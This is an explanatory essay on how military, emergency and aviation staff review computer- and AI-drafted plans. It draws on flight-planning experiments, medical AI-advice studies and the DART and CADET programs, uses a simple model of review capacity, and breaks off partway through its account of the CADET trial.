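# Checking complex plans when AI drafts them faster than staff can review them

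## How plans are made and checked, and what happens when drafts arrive faster

To soldiers and emergency managers, a plan is a set of actions, resources and timings meant to reach a goal, in a form that other people can carry out. Those people seldom wrote the plan, and they have little chance to test its assumptions once they start acting on it. In armed forces and disaster agencies, someone who can approve, change or reject the plan therefore reviews it before it becomes an order.

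For most of the history of this work, drafting was slow. A staff (the officers or officials who prepare and check plans for a decision-maker) could spend days on a draft for a single operation and a year on a plan for a war. AI systems now produce draft plans in seconds, as the US Air Force's planning contests of 2025 and 2026 showed, while a careful human check still takes minutes, hours or weeks. The number of drafts can grow tenfold overnight, much faster than the number of people competent to read them.

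### From a task to an approved plan

A military staff begins with a task from a higher headquarters. Its officers work out what the task requires, what they know about the situation and what they will have to assume. They then sketch several candidate plans, called courses of action, and play each one through against a likely enemy response, usually over a map with one officer arguing the enemy's side. After they compare the results, the commander picks one plan, often with changes. The staff writes the full order only after that choice, with annexes on intelligence, supply, communications and other subjects. The US Army calls this sequence the military decision-making process. It includes some checking, since an officer who plays the enemy well is already reviewing the plan.

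The largest American plans go through a much longer review, described in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Management and Review of Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP)-Tasked Plans* (2011, since replaced by a 2019 edition). A combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region or a function such as transport, writes the plan, and the Secretary of Defense approves it. Senior officials discuss the plan with the commander three times before approval, first covering the mission and assumptions, then the concept, then the finished plan. They discuss it again at intervals after approval.

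Before the Secretary sees the finished version, the Joint Staff sends it to the other commands, the armed services, the National Guard Bureau and agencies such as the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Logistics Agency. Reviewers grade each comment they make. An "execution-critical" comment concerns a major deficiency that may prevent anyone from carrying out the plan as written, such as a serious supply shortage or a violation of the law. A general, an admiral or a civilian of equal rank must endorse it. A "substantive" comment concerns a lesser fault, and an "administrative" one concerns outdated references and wrong terms. The planners must answer each execution-critical comment within 15 working days. They need only be ready to explain themselves on substantive comments, and they may ignore administrative ones.

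The Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed 30 days for this round of comments, and about 13 weeks from the start of the round to the Secretary's briefing. Those periods made sense when the Pentagon hoped to cut drafting time to one year, and eventually to six months. If drafting took seconds, the 13 weeks would be almost the whole process.

No single reviewing agency can stop a plan. Reviewers comment, and the command that wrote the plan works through the comments. The Joint Staff's planning directorate can downgrade an execution-critical comment after talking to the office that sent it, and disputes not settled at lower levels can go up to the service chiefs. The procedure included one safeguard against rubber-stamp reviews. A commander whose plan had hardly changed could ask for a review on paper instead of a meeting, but generally not twice in a row, because the practice "stifles robust discussion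 of plans".

Other military planning is faster. American air headquarters plan each day's flights on a 72-hour cycle, in which separate teams propose targets, match weapons to them, allot aircraft and issue the order. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue in *Beyond Targeting* that AI could shorten this decades-old cycle considerably. They write about decision-support systems, which prepare options or assessments for a person who makes the decision. Their best-known example is the Maven Smart System. In 2022, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do targeting work that had occupied 2,000 people in 2003. By early 2026 every American combatant command had licences for it. Presumably some of those 2,000 people also caught mistakes in passing, for example by noticing that a figure looked wrong while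 copying it from one form to another. Nobody would have counted this as review, and it is lost when people no longer do the copying.

Emergency agencies make two kinds of plans. In an American county, a group of officials writes the standing plan. They meet with the fire service, the police, hospitals and utilities, list the likely hazards, agree who does what, circulate a draft and test it in an exercise before the county's leaders adopt it. This can take many months. During a fire or flood, a planning team uses crews' reports to write an action plan for the next 12 or 24 hours, and the incident commander has to read and approve it in whatever time is left before the new shift starts.

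### What reviewers look for

The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave reviewers five criteria. Suppose that a commander has orders to evacuate 3,000 civilians from a port city within four days. A plan could fail each criterion in turn:

- Adequacy: the plan, carried out as written, would accomplish the mission, and its assumptions are reasonable and valid. A plan to ship out everyone who reaches the harbour fails if a thousand of the civilians live in a town inland and have no transport.
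- Feasibility: the available resources are enough, in the time available. A plan that depends on two ships six days' sailing away fails.
- Acceptability: the plan is proportionate, lawful and worth its expected cost. A plan to open the road to the harbour by shelling a crowded district fails, even if it would get all 3,000 people out.
- Completeness: the plan covers every assigned task, along with the forces, their movement, their supply, the timings and the conditions that end the mission. A plan that puts the civilians ashore in another country, with nobody there to feed or house them, fails.
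- Compliance with joint doctrine, the common rules of the armed services, as far as possible. A plan that gives the evacuation force two commanders of equal authority fails, because doctrine calls for one.

The criteria take very different amounts of work to check. A careful reader can judge completeness by comparing the order with a list of assigned tasks. Acceptability requires a lawyer and someone with the authority to decide what the mission is worth. The most work comes from the part of adequacy that requires valid assumptions, because a reviewer may have to leave the building to check them.

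### Consistency, limits and the state of the world

It helps to sort the work of a reviewer by what the reviewer needs in order to do it.

Checking a plan for contradictions requires only the plan itself. For example, the convoy might leave at six in the main text but at eight in the transport annex, or the same helicopter might be due in two places at noon. People have to read patiently to find such faults and they tire of it, while computers are good at finding them.

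A check against known limits needs the plan and reference tables that show, for example, how far the helicopter flies on a full tank, what weight the bridge carries, and how long a crew may work before it must rest. If the tables are right, a plan that passes is viable, meaning that it can work within the real limits of time, fuel, weapons, weather and people. Software can do much of this checking too, and some programs can reject a bad draft before anyone reads it.

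Checking what a plan assumes about the world requires evidence from outside the plan, because a plan can have correct calculations and stay within every limit but still send people to the wrong building. Staff may need to confirm, for example, that a bridge is still standing or that a warehouse marked as an ammunition store hasn't become a clinic. In targeting, intelligence staff use the term "vetting" for checking that the information behind a proposed target is accurate and current.

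This last check is hard to speed up because most of its time is spent waiting for a satellite to pass over, the cloud to clear, a patrol to drive out to the bridge or the harbourmaster to answer the telephone. Faster software shortens none of these waits, and it can't establish whether the bridge is standing in June if nobody has looked at it since March. It can help a little by flagging the oldest facts in a plan or two reports that disagree, and a staff with a backlog of unread photographs would gain a lot from a program that sorts them.

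If a staff buys a second program to check the first and both read the same database, the second will confirm any mistakes the database holds. An independent check does not rely on the data, software or assumptions that produced the plan. Without one, agreement between two programs is weak evidence that the plan is sound. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the chief obstacle to AI in both of the planning tasks they studied, ammunition supply and air tasking, was getting access to the data, much of which individual units keep in slides and home-made spreadsheets. A reviewer who needs to know how many shells an artillery battery has left may therefore have to contact the unit directly.

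The unit may also give a wrong answer. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls how the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and in a later survey only 2 percent of American commanders thought the measure was effective. Even when analysts in Washington added the counts correctly, the totals were still wrong. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, also draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, to argue that nobody can predict the effects of a move with certainty because each side reacts to the other. Reviewers therefore cannot look up some of a plan's assumptions, such as what the enemy will do. They can only argue about them with somebody who knows the enemy well, which also takes time.

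### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias and complacency weaken a review even when reviewers have enough time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a reviewer approves a route because the software ranked it first, or overlooks a closed road because the software gave no warning. Complacency means paying less attention to a system that has usually been right. After two hundred good drafts, a reviewer looks at the next one less often and less carefully, without having decided to trust it.

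Both habits make some sense. A good tool saves time because people rely on it, and someone who rechecked every sum from a reliable calculator would get little done. The harm comes on the rare occasion when the tool is wrong, because by then the reviewer is out of practice at noticing errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on overloaded review, summarizes an observation the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made decades ago. She observed that automation leaves people the tasks that suit them worst: watching a system that usually works, and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way.

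People tend to believe text that is easy to read, as Naito notes, and language models write readable text whether or not it is accurate. A tired captain's muddled paragraph at least puts the reader on guard. Requiring machines to explain their suggestions, the obvious remedy, has often failed to reduce automation bias.

### The arithmetic of review

Shortage of time is a separate problem from either habit. Naito writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. When the work exceeds this limit, reviewers leave some items unread or read every item less thoroughly, and either way they find a smaller share of the errors.

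Suppose a headquarters staff has four reviewers, each with six hours a day for checking plans, and a thorough check takes three hours (these numbers are invented). The reviewers have 24 hours a day in total, so the staff's review capacity, the number of plans it can check thoroughly in a day, is 8. The staff drafts about 8 plans a day, so the reviewers can keep up. Then it acquires an AI planner and receives 80 drafts.

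The staff can keep its review standard and let the queue grow by 72 plans a day. After a five-day week, 360 drafts are waiting, which is 45 working days of review, and any that depended on that week's weather can no longer be used. The staff can also divide its 24 hours of daily review time equally, which gives each draft 18 minutes, or check one plan in ten properly and approve the rest unread.

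To compare these choices, we assume that a check lasting t minutes finds a share of the errors in a plan equal to 1 − exp(−t/90), which we call the detection rate. Every 90 minutes of checking then finds about 63% of the remaining errors, so the detection rate is about 18% after 18 minutes and about 86% after three hours. We also assume that one plan in ten contains a serious error, whoever drafted it, and that reviewers fix the errors they find.

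| What the staff does | Share of errors found in approved plans | Serious errors approved per day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 drafts, three hours each | 86% | 0.1 |
| 80 drafts, 18 minutes each | 18% | 6.5 |
| 80 drafts, 8 checked for three hours, 72 approved unread | 9% | 7.3 |
| 80 drafts, 8 checked for three hours, 72 left in the queue | 86% | 0.1 |

If staff divide their review time equally among the plans, they go from missing about one error every nine days to missing six or seven a day. That is about sixty times as many, because ten times as many plans go out and each is about six times as likely to contain a missed error.

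The staff might not notice, because reviewers who used to find about 0.7 errors a day now find about 1.5, and a chart of errors caught would make the review look twice as effective. Naito makes the general point that an institution learns from the errors it detects, and the ones it misses do not appear in its records until something goes wrong.

The curve is a guess, and some of the results depend on it. Giving every plan an 18-minute check beats fully checking one in ten only because the curve assumes that the first minutes of a check are the most productive. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes just to understand a complicated plan, an 18-minute check finds nothing and the sample does better. There is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect, that reviewers catch less when they have less time. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after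 a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and a smaller share of those patents turn out to be valid. This evidence comes from real reviewers working under time pressure, but reviewing patent applications may differ from reviewing battle plans.

The same model also provides a good argument for accepting the faster drafts. The calculations above assumed that the AI errs as often as the old staff did, but it may err less. Under the old arrangement, an approved plan had a 1.35% chance of containing an uncaught serious error (a 10% error rate times the 13.5% of errors that reviewers missed). With 18-minute checks, the new plans match that figure if the AI errs in about 1.65% of its drafts. If it errs less often than that, each approved plan is safer than before, even with the shorter review.

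At that point the review makes little difference. Even with no human check, an AI that erred in fewer than 1.35% of its drafts would beat the old arrangement, and the four reviewers' 24 hours of work raise that threshold only to 1.65%. Safety then depends mainly on the quality of the drafts, so the staff needs good grounds for its estimate of that quality. Complacency weakens the review further, since people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of those that occur.

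The acceptable error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per plan or per day. At an AI error rate of 1.65%, each plan is as safe as before, but 80 plans go out a day, with about 1.1 undetected errors among them instead of 0.1. Keeping the daily number at 0.1 would require an AI error rate below about 0.17%. Naito argues that the absolute number of failures is what matters when errors do severe harm. That seems right for air strikes, where every extra plan creates a new danger, but wrong for a flood in which 80 villages need evacuation plans and only 8 would otherwise get one, since the other 72 would be no safer without a plan.

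The figures change again if the staff carries out only a few of the drafts. This may be the most common case, since courses of action are drafted to give the commander a choice. Say that 80 drafts arrive and the commander will use 8. If reviewers spend 18 minutes on each of the 80 and the commander then picks 8 at random, about 0.65 errors a day reach the people in the field. That is a tenth of the earlier figure but still about six times the original 0.1. If the commander picks first and reviewers then spend three hours on each of the 8, the figure returns to 0.1, so the extra drafts add no errors in the field.

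Choosing takes time too. If the reviewers skim all 80 plans for six minutes each to help the commander choose, that uses eight of their 24 hours and leaves two hours for each plan chosen. About 0.2 errors a day then get through. Commanders pick the plan that looks best, but it may look best because of an error. For example, a plan may show the column arriving first because the software wrongly treats a bridge as open. The chosen plans could therefore be worse than the average draft, which makes it more important to check them after the choice.

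All of this counts hours of reviewer time, but a headquarters may reach its deadline before it runs out of those hours. Four reviewers with a free afternoon can't help a commander who must act within 15 minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, in a statement quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, praised AI tools for turning work that took hours or days into seconds. The commander decides whether to use the time saved for review or to attack earlier.

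The commander can also choose the number of drafts. Naito built the theory for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit and nobody inside controls the volume. There, adding reviewers only delays the overload. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff postpones it by 2.6 years. But a headquarters that runs its own AI planner can ask for five drafts instead of eighty. If its reviewers are overloaded, someone at the headquarters either chose to request that many drafts or felt that the enemy's pace left no alternative.

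The table does not separate errors by kind, and a staff with 18 minutes will probably not cut all its checks equally. It has time to do at least some of the reading for consistency and looking up of limits, but not to telephone the harbourmaster. A hurried review can therefore have every box ticked when nobody has tested the plan's assumptions about actual conditions.

So to judge a human review of a plan, one has to know whether the reviewer checked the plan's consistency, its limits, or its picture of the world. One also has to know who the reviewer was, whether they could have drafted such a plan unaided, and how much time they had for each plan and before a decision was due. It also matters whether the reviewer had information that the drafter, human or machine, had not already used, and whether rejecting the plan would have stopped anything.

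## Pilots and dispatchers reviewing computer-drafted flight plans

Airliners often have to change route in flight because a storm grows, an airport closes or a passenger falls ill. The pilots work out the new route with air traffic controllers and the airline's dispatcher, who prepares and amends flight plans from the ground. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy gave 30 airline pilots an experimental computer tool for this job and recorded how its suggestions affected the routes they chose.

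The tool showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, up to four possible routes and the weather, either current or forecast. A second screen listed the turbulence on each leg, and the fuel and time that each route would take. The researchers built three versions:

- Sketching: the pilot draws a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer works out altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
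- Constraints: the pilot can also set a destination and the most turbulence and rain he will accept, then ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- Automatic: the computer also proposes a route unasked, as soon as the flight appears on the screen. It looks for a route with no turbulence and no rain.

The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each version, trained them for about an hour and a half, and had them all replan the same four flights in the same order. The pilots thought aloud as they worked. Afterwards, according to Smith and McCoy's 1991 progress report, *Enroute Flight Planning*, the researchers asked each pilot to assess the full range of possible routes, including any he had not considered.

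### Flights on which the computer's route was sound

The first flight, from Portland to the Chicago area, ran into a solid line of thunderstorms. All 30 pilots went north of it. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 flew the one it offered, which turned back south close behind the storm. Of the ten who had to sketch their own routes, only two chose that one, and six stayed farther from the storm.

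The recordings suggest why. A sketcher had to choose each leg separately, so he zoomed in on the point where he could turn south and saw how near the next leg came to the storm's forecast position. That made him wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go," one sketcher said. The other pilots mostly looked at the finished route on the national map, where it seemed fine.

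Both routes were reasonable, so the extra caution gained nothing on this flight, and two sketchers wasted some fuel by leaving their original course too late. But the difference between the groups was too large to put down to chance, and it surprised the researchers. They had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but hadn't noticed that this flight would show it, which they admitted was the same oversight the pilots had made.

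On the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, the computer clearly helped. Pilots could pass north or south of the weather. The storm to the south looked smaller, but the southern route had headwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the winds. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with access to computer-generated routes went north.

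The fourth flight had one isolated storm near Dallas, and the version pilots used made no clear difference to the route they chose. Seven pilots with the automatic version took the computer's northern route, against five in each of the other groups. The southern route took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel, but it kept clear of the storm, which was drifting north. Pilots disagreed about whether that was worth the extra time and fuel, and there was no objectively right answer.

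### The flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio

The researchers chose the third flight because they knew the computer would handle it badly. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. The computer first suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have merged with the aircraft between them. The program assumed the forecast was correct, so it rated the gap as smooth and dry. A western route was better, but it involved some light turbulence and rain, so the computer offered it only if a pilot relaxed the limits on both.

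One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten with the constraints version and four of the ten with the automatic version.

Those four pilots may not have simply done as the computer suggested. By the usual measures of a diligent review, the pilots with the automatic version did best. Nine of the ten worked out routes on both sides of the weather in detail, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the constraints group.

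One reviewer compared the computer's eastern route with the original route before looking at the weather. He then sketched a western route, but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet on the last third of it. That left the eastern route, which he accepted. Several others did the same. They rejected the western route for a single fault, saw no third option, and went back to the eastern one without asking what would happen if the storms beside it moved.

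A pilot with the constraints version also received the eastern route first, sketched a western one, and found turbulence on it. But he raised the altitude of that leg to avoid the turbulence, studied how the weather was developing, and flew west.

Smith and McCoy reported that in the debriefing, the four pilots with the automatic version who had chosen the eastern route called it a very poor choice. They evidently knew enough about thunderstorms to reject it, and did so once someone asked them to judge all the routes together.

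### Why checking the route did not expose the fault

The computer had searched for a route with no forecast turbulence, and the pilots then compared routes on a display of forecast turbulence. The display was bound to show turbulence on the western route and none on the eastern one. A pilot could spend a long time on this comparison and only repeat the computer's search. It was not an independent check, because it used the same forecast and also assumed the forecast would come true.

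The pilots could contribute their knowledge that forecasts go wrong. Pilots who sketched their own routes used that knowledge more because drawing each leg made them look closely at the nearest storm. Pilots who received a complete route had less reason to look there. Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" was too shallow a label for what had happened. The label suggests telling pilots to trust the computer less, but these pilots already distrusted it enough to draw up an alternative.

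Planning by hand did not guarantee a good route either. The sketcher who chose the eastern route did so without any suggestion. At each point he picked the next leg that looked farthest from the nearest storm, and he never compared the two directions as a whole. Another sketcher's route went all the way around the weather to the east and needed 24% more fuel than the western route.

The numbers for this flight are small. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer NASA report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one version caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, but that was four pilots instead of one, in groups of ten. A gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 30% of the time even if the two versions had the same effect. The flights also came in a fixed order, so pilots with the automatic version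 had received two good routes before the bad one, and some of the effect may be ordinary complacency.

The stronger evidence for a real effect comes from the first flight, where the groups clearly differed in how closely they looked at the forecast, and from a repetition of the experiment. Layton, McCoy and colleagues ran the same test with 27 airline dispatchers (*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, 1993). Smith, McCoy and Layton considered the pilots and dispatchers together in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997). They concluded that a suggestion that arrives early in a person's own assessment changes how that person reads the situation and judges the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly push the person towards a poor decision.

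### Studying the problem before seeing the proposal

In 1994 Layton and colleagues proposed several changes to the tool. The computer could show its best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. It could warn when a route ran close to a developing storm, or withhold that route. Crews and dispatchers could review each other's proposed routes. The researchers also noted that pilots offered several routes might consider only those and miss a better one.

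The 1997 finding about early suggestions points to a simpler remedy, in which reviewers study the problem and sketch an answer before they see the computer's. Philip Smith, one of the flight-planning researchers, also helped test a tool based on a similar idea in blood-bank work. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) gave medical technologists a "critiquing" program, which comments on a person's own solution instead of supplying one. Across four cases, the technologists who used it made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than a group with no computer support. This is good evidence that critiquing is better than no help, but the experiment did not compare it with showing technologists the computer's answer first.

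Planning first takes time. On the San Antonio flight, two of the people sketching routes made six attempts each before settling on one. Layton and colleagues warned that in an emergency such a search could use up time and attention that the crew needs for other things.

For a headquarters, the time reviewers need to sketch their own plans first depends on how many separate problems the drafts address. Suppose the hypothetical staff in the previous section, with 80 drafts and 24 hours of reviewer time a day, need half an hour for each rough plan. If the drafts are evacuation plans for 80 different villages, the sketches alone would take 40 hours, more than the staff have in a day. If they are 80 courses of action for one operation, each of the four reviewers can make one sketch before opening any drafts, which takes two hours in total. The sketch can be crude. On the San Antonio flight, it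 would have been enough to note that there were two ways around the storms and that the storms might move.

### Newer experiments with AI suggestions

Current planning software can allow for an uncertain forecast, so the specific fault in the 1990s program can be fixed. Fixing it would not settle whether people still follow wrong suggestions, and most of the recent evidence on that question comes from medicine.

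*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced radiologists. Experience protected the radiologists somewhat, whereas Layton and colleagues found no link between pilots' experience and their performance. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the drop comes from losing a useful hint. In a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, summarized in *Cognitive reshaping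 and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below a baseline.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial in real clinics, found little sign that a chatbot's assessments influenced physicians' notes. Some physicians received the chatbot's assessment of a patient before the visit. When the researchers tried to tell these physicians' notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot, they did little better than guessing. They took this as strong evidence that the physicians hadn't simply adopted the chatbot's conclusions. It is weaker evidence that physicians wouldn't adopt its errors, because if the chatbot was usually right, the notes would look alike whether or not anyone copied it. The physicians could also question and examine the patient, which gave them evidence besides the chatbot's assessment.

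People can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with the model spent 519 seconds on a case, compared with 565 for the others. Neither difference between the two groups of physicians was statistically significant.

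There is less research on the remedy. In 2021, Buçinca and others tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer, including having them commit to their own answer first. These measures reduced overreliance, but people tended to dislike the ones that worked best.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested a lighter approach on tasks closer to staff work. Their 214 participants used an AI that first wrote a plan for a writing task and then a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Doing both exercises was no better and may have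 been worse. Participants thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, so a staff that chose its review method by reviewers' preference could choose the wrong one. The experiment covered only writing tasks. It also didn't test whether participants would have done better by making their own plan first, because they all saw the AI's plan before answering any questions.

Committing to an answer also has a drawback, because people defend what they have already decided. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%, even after the researchers allowed for which answer was right. The sample is small and the researchers planned the analysis only after the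 experiment, but the result suggests that a reviewer who is confident in a bad sketch may reject a good draft.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is the recent test closest to military planning. In May 2025, the researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target. The cadets answered, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn had published in 2024. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, which the researchers tentatively credit to their training. But the cadets also answered later than the public, when AI tools were more familiar, which may explain part of the difference.

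Both groups had to identify the target before they saw any advice. An officer who opens a finished AI draft on a busy shift skips that step unless the headquarters requires it, so the cadets may have done better in the study than they would at work.

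## American deployment and battle-planning software, 1990 to 2003

The pilots in the flight-planning experiments reviewed one route at a time, but planners moving an army overseas have to schedule thousands of journeys, too many to check by eye. The US armed forces faced this job in August 1990, when American troops began leaving for Saudi Arabia five days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. By that winter some of their planners had a new program, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), funded by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Admirers later claimed that its use in the war had repaid 30 years of government spending on AI research.

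DART worked on a table called time-phased force and deployment data, "tip-fid" for short. Each line covers one unit or one load of cargo and gives its passenger count and tonnage, its starting point, its ports of departure and arrival, the earliest and latest acceptable arrival dates, and the day the commander needs it at its destination. A medium-sized table has about 7,000 lines and a large one 40,000. The lines depend on each other. For example, if tanks reach port a week before the soldiers who unload ships, the tanks have to stay on board until those soldiers arrive.

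### What DART checked

*Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992), written by the program's developers, lists about 30 ready-made searches for faulty lines. A planner could use them to find dates that were missing or out of order, a load with the same port for departure and arrival, air cargo that no aircraft could carry, or a unit with more passengers than its authorized strength. Other searches compared a unit's troops with a reference file of what such a unit normally has. All of these searches check for consistency or against known limits.

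Planners ran a simulation to find out whether they had enough transport. They entered the available aircraft, ships and ports, specified whether the Suez and Panama canals would be open, and saw when the loads would arrive. If too many came late, they changed the list or the fleet and ran the simulation again. With the older systems, planners often waited days between running a simulation and making changes based on it, but Berliner and colleagues reported that the new software reduced the wait to minutes.

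That comparison comes only from the developers, and their figures for whole jobs were targets, not measurements. DART was supposed to let a staff edit a medium-sized list in six hours during a crisis and analyse three courses of action in two hours. Six hours for 7,000 lines is about three seconds a line, or 18 seconds if six planners share the work. The designers did not expect anyone to read that fast. A planner could select every line that shared some feature and change them all with one command, which presumably applied a mistake to all of them as quickly as a correction.

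The developers expected the bottleneck to move from the computer to the planner. They thought planners would need more training in planning itself, and that easier access to data might create a need for better data.

### The Gulf deployment

DART came too late to help in the worst weeks of the deployment. The forces began with a draft plan for defending Saudi Arabia and a large shared database, the Joint Operation Planning and Execution System (JOPES), which held the deployment lists. Matthews and Holt (1995), in *So Many, So Much, So Far, So Fast*, the official history of the US Transportation Command's part in the war, record that the draft list included equipment retired years earlier and units that no longer existed. The database jammed as the deployment began. Central Command, the headquarters running the operation, changed its airlift priorities seven times on one day in mid-August.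 At some airfields, nobody knew why an aircraft had arrived. One aircraft flew to Oklahoma to pick up a medical unit that wasn't ready to leave.

Central Command restored some order by freezing the list every day and reserving for itself the right to change it. Unauthorized changes continued, but by 24 August the system was working roughly as its designers had intended. Before the freezes, a line that an officer checked in the morning might change by the afternoon, so checking it was hardly worth the effort.

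People still had to confirm that each line matched a real load. The procedure required every unit to validate its entries five days before departure by confirming how many passengers and how much cargo would be at a given place on a given day. The airlift command then had two days to schedule the aircraft. *Army Experiences with Deployment Planning in Operation Desert Shield* (Stucker and Kameny, 1993), a study by the research institute RAND, found that few units could do this. They were receiving people and supplies until they boarded, and many took more cargo than expected. The airlift command could not meet its deadline either. For the early flights from the United States, it telephoned each unit about two days ahead to ask whether the unit would be ready. Because the people who answered could see the cargo, the calls provided an independent check that searching the database could not.

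DART reached the American headquarters in Europe in November, in time for the second wave of troops. Stucker and Kameny describe a more modest use of it than later claims do. Planners used it to track how many ships they needed and to make daily backups of parts of the database. Staff at two headquarters also said that one of its major benefits was finding missing or inconsistent data, because JOPES did very little error checking. They then had to correct each error in both systems, because they were afraid that copying the whole file across would wipe out good entries. Their fear was reasonable, because earlier in the planning the US Army's headquarters in Europe had loaded its version of the list and erased all the changes another headquarters had just entered.

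Planners took 15 to 20 days to build the first useful list in August, without DART, and about 10 days to build the one for the move from Europe, with it. But by November the situation was also steadier, the planners in Europe knew JOPES better, and they had a good earlier plan to start from, so the software does not explain the whole difference, and perhaps not most of it.

In the move from Europe, planners also calculated correctly from a wrong assumption. Central Command needed two heavy divisions, a cavalry regiment and their support units to reach Saudi Arabia from Germany by 15 January 1991. The Transportation Command found that this was feasible if it set aside enough ships and aircraft, but its planners had assumed that the move would start at once. It started several weeks later, and much of the cargo arrived several weeks after 15 January. Faster software would have given the same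 answer sooner, but correcting it required someone to ask when the President would announce the deployment and then redo the calculation.

At first, even the cargo list was partly a guess. General Hansford Johnson, the head of the Transportation Command, said of JOPES, "Garbage in-garbage out". Planners in Europe began with the reference file of typical units, while supply officers went out to count and measure their actual vehicles. Their early estimates of the cargo were still off by about a million square feet of deck space, or 5 to 10%.

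### Why planners bypassed one system and took up the other

Johnson recalled that the first units to leave had never used JOPES in a real operation and did not want to. The airlift command therefore sent an aircraft every hour to a few main bases and loaded whatever was waiting. Its operations chief, Major General Vernon Kondra, at first telephoned the other headquarters directly. This moved troops quickly, but nobody could see the deployment as a whole. Kondra soon concluded that working outside the system "was a dumb way to do business". Matthews and Holt blame much of the trouble on lack of practice, since the services ran their own systems in peacetime and used JOPES only in exercises or emergencies.

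DART had some advantages here. Its developers did their most intensive work in the autumn of 1990, on needs that the Transportation Command had identified during the deployment. It ran on ordinary commercial workstations, had maps and menus, and took its lists from the database that planners already had to use, so they could try it without giving up JOPES. They also kept control of the result, because the simulation worked on a copy of the list and could change the original only through the program's editor.

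### CADET and the officers who graded it

DART scheduled the movement of forces that people had already chosen. By 2000 the US Army was testing CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, which planned battles for a brigade, a force of several thousand soldiers. Officers supplied a sketch with unit symbols and arrows on a map, and a short written statement of who would attack where and why. CADET broke this down into detailed tasks, assigned them to units, and estimated routes, timings, supplies and losses. It also had to estimate how the enemy would react and plan a response, which *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) treats as the crucial part of the job. The finished plan was a "synchronization matrix", a table with time periods across the top and a row for each kind of activity, such as manoeuvre, intelligence or supply.

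*AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes a three-day trial at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in which eight majors and lieutenant colonels with 11 to 23 years of service took part. After four hours of training, the officers split into two groups of four. On the second day, one group planned an operation by hand, while the other used CADET together with programs for entering the sketch and the statement. On the third day, the groups swapped methods and worked on a similar scenario. Each time, each group had to produce three sketched courses of action and a full matrix for the one it thought best.

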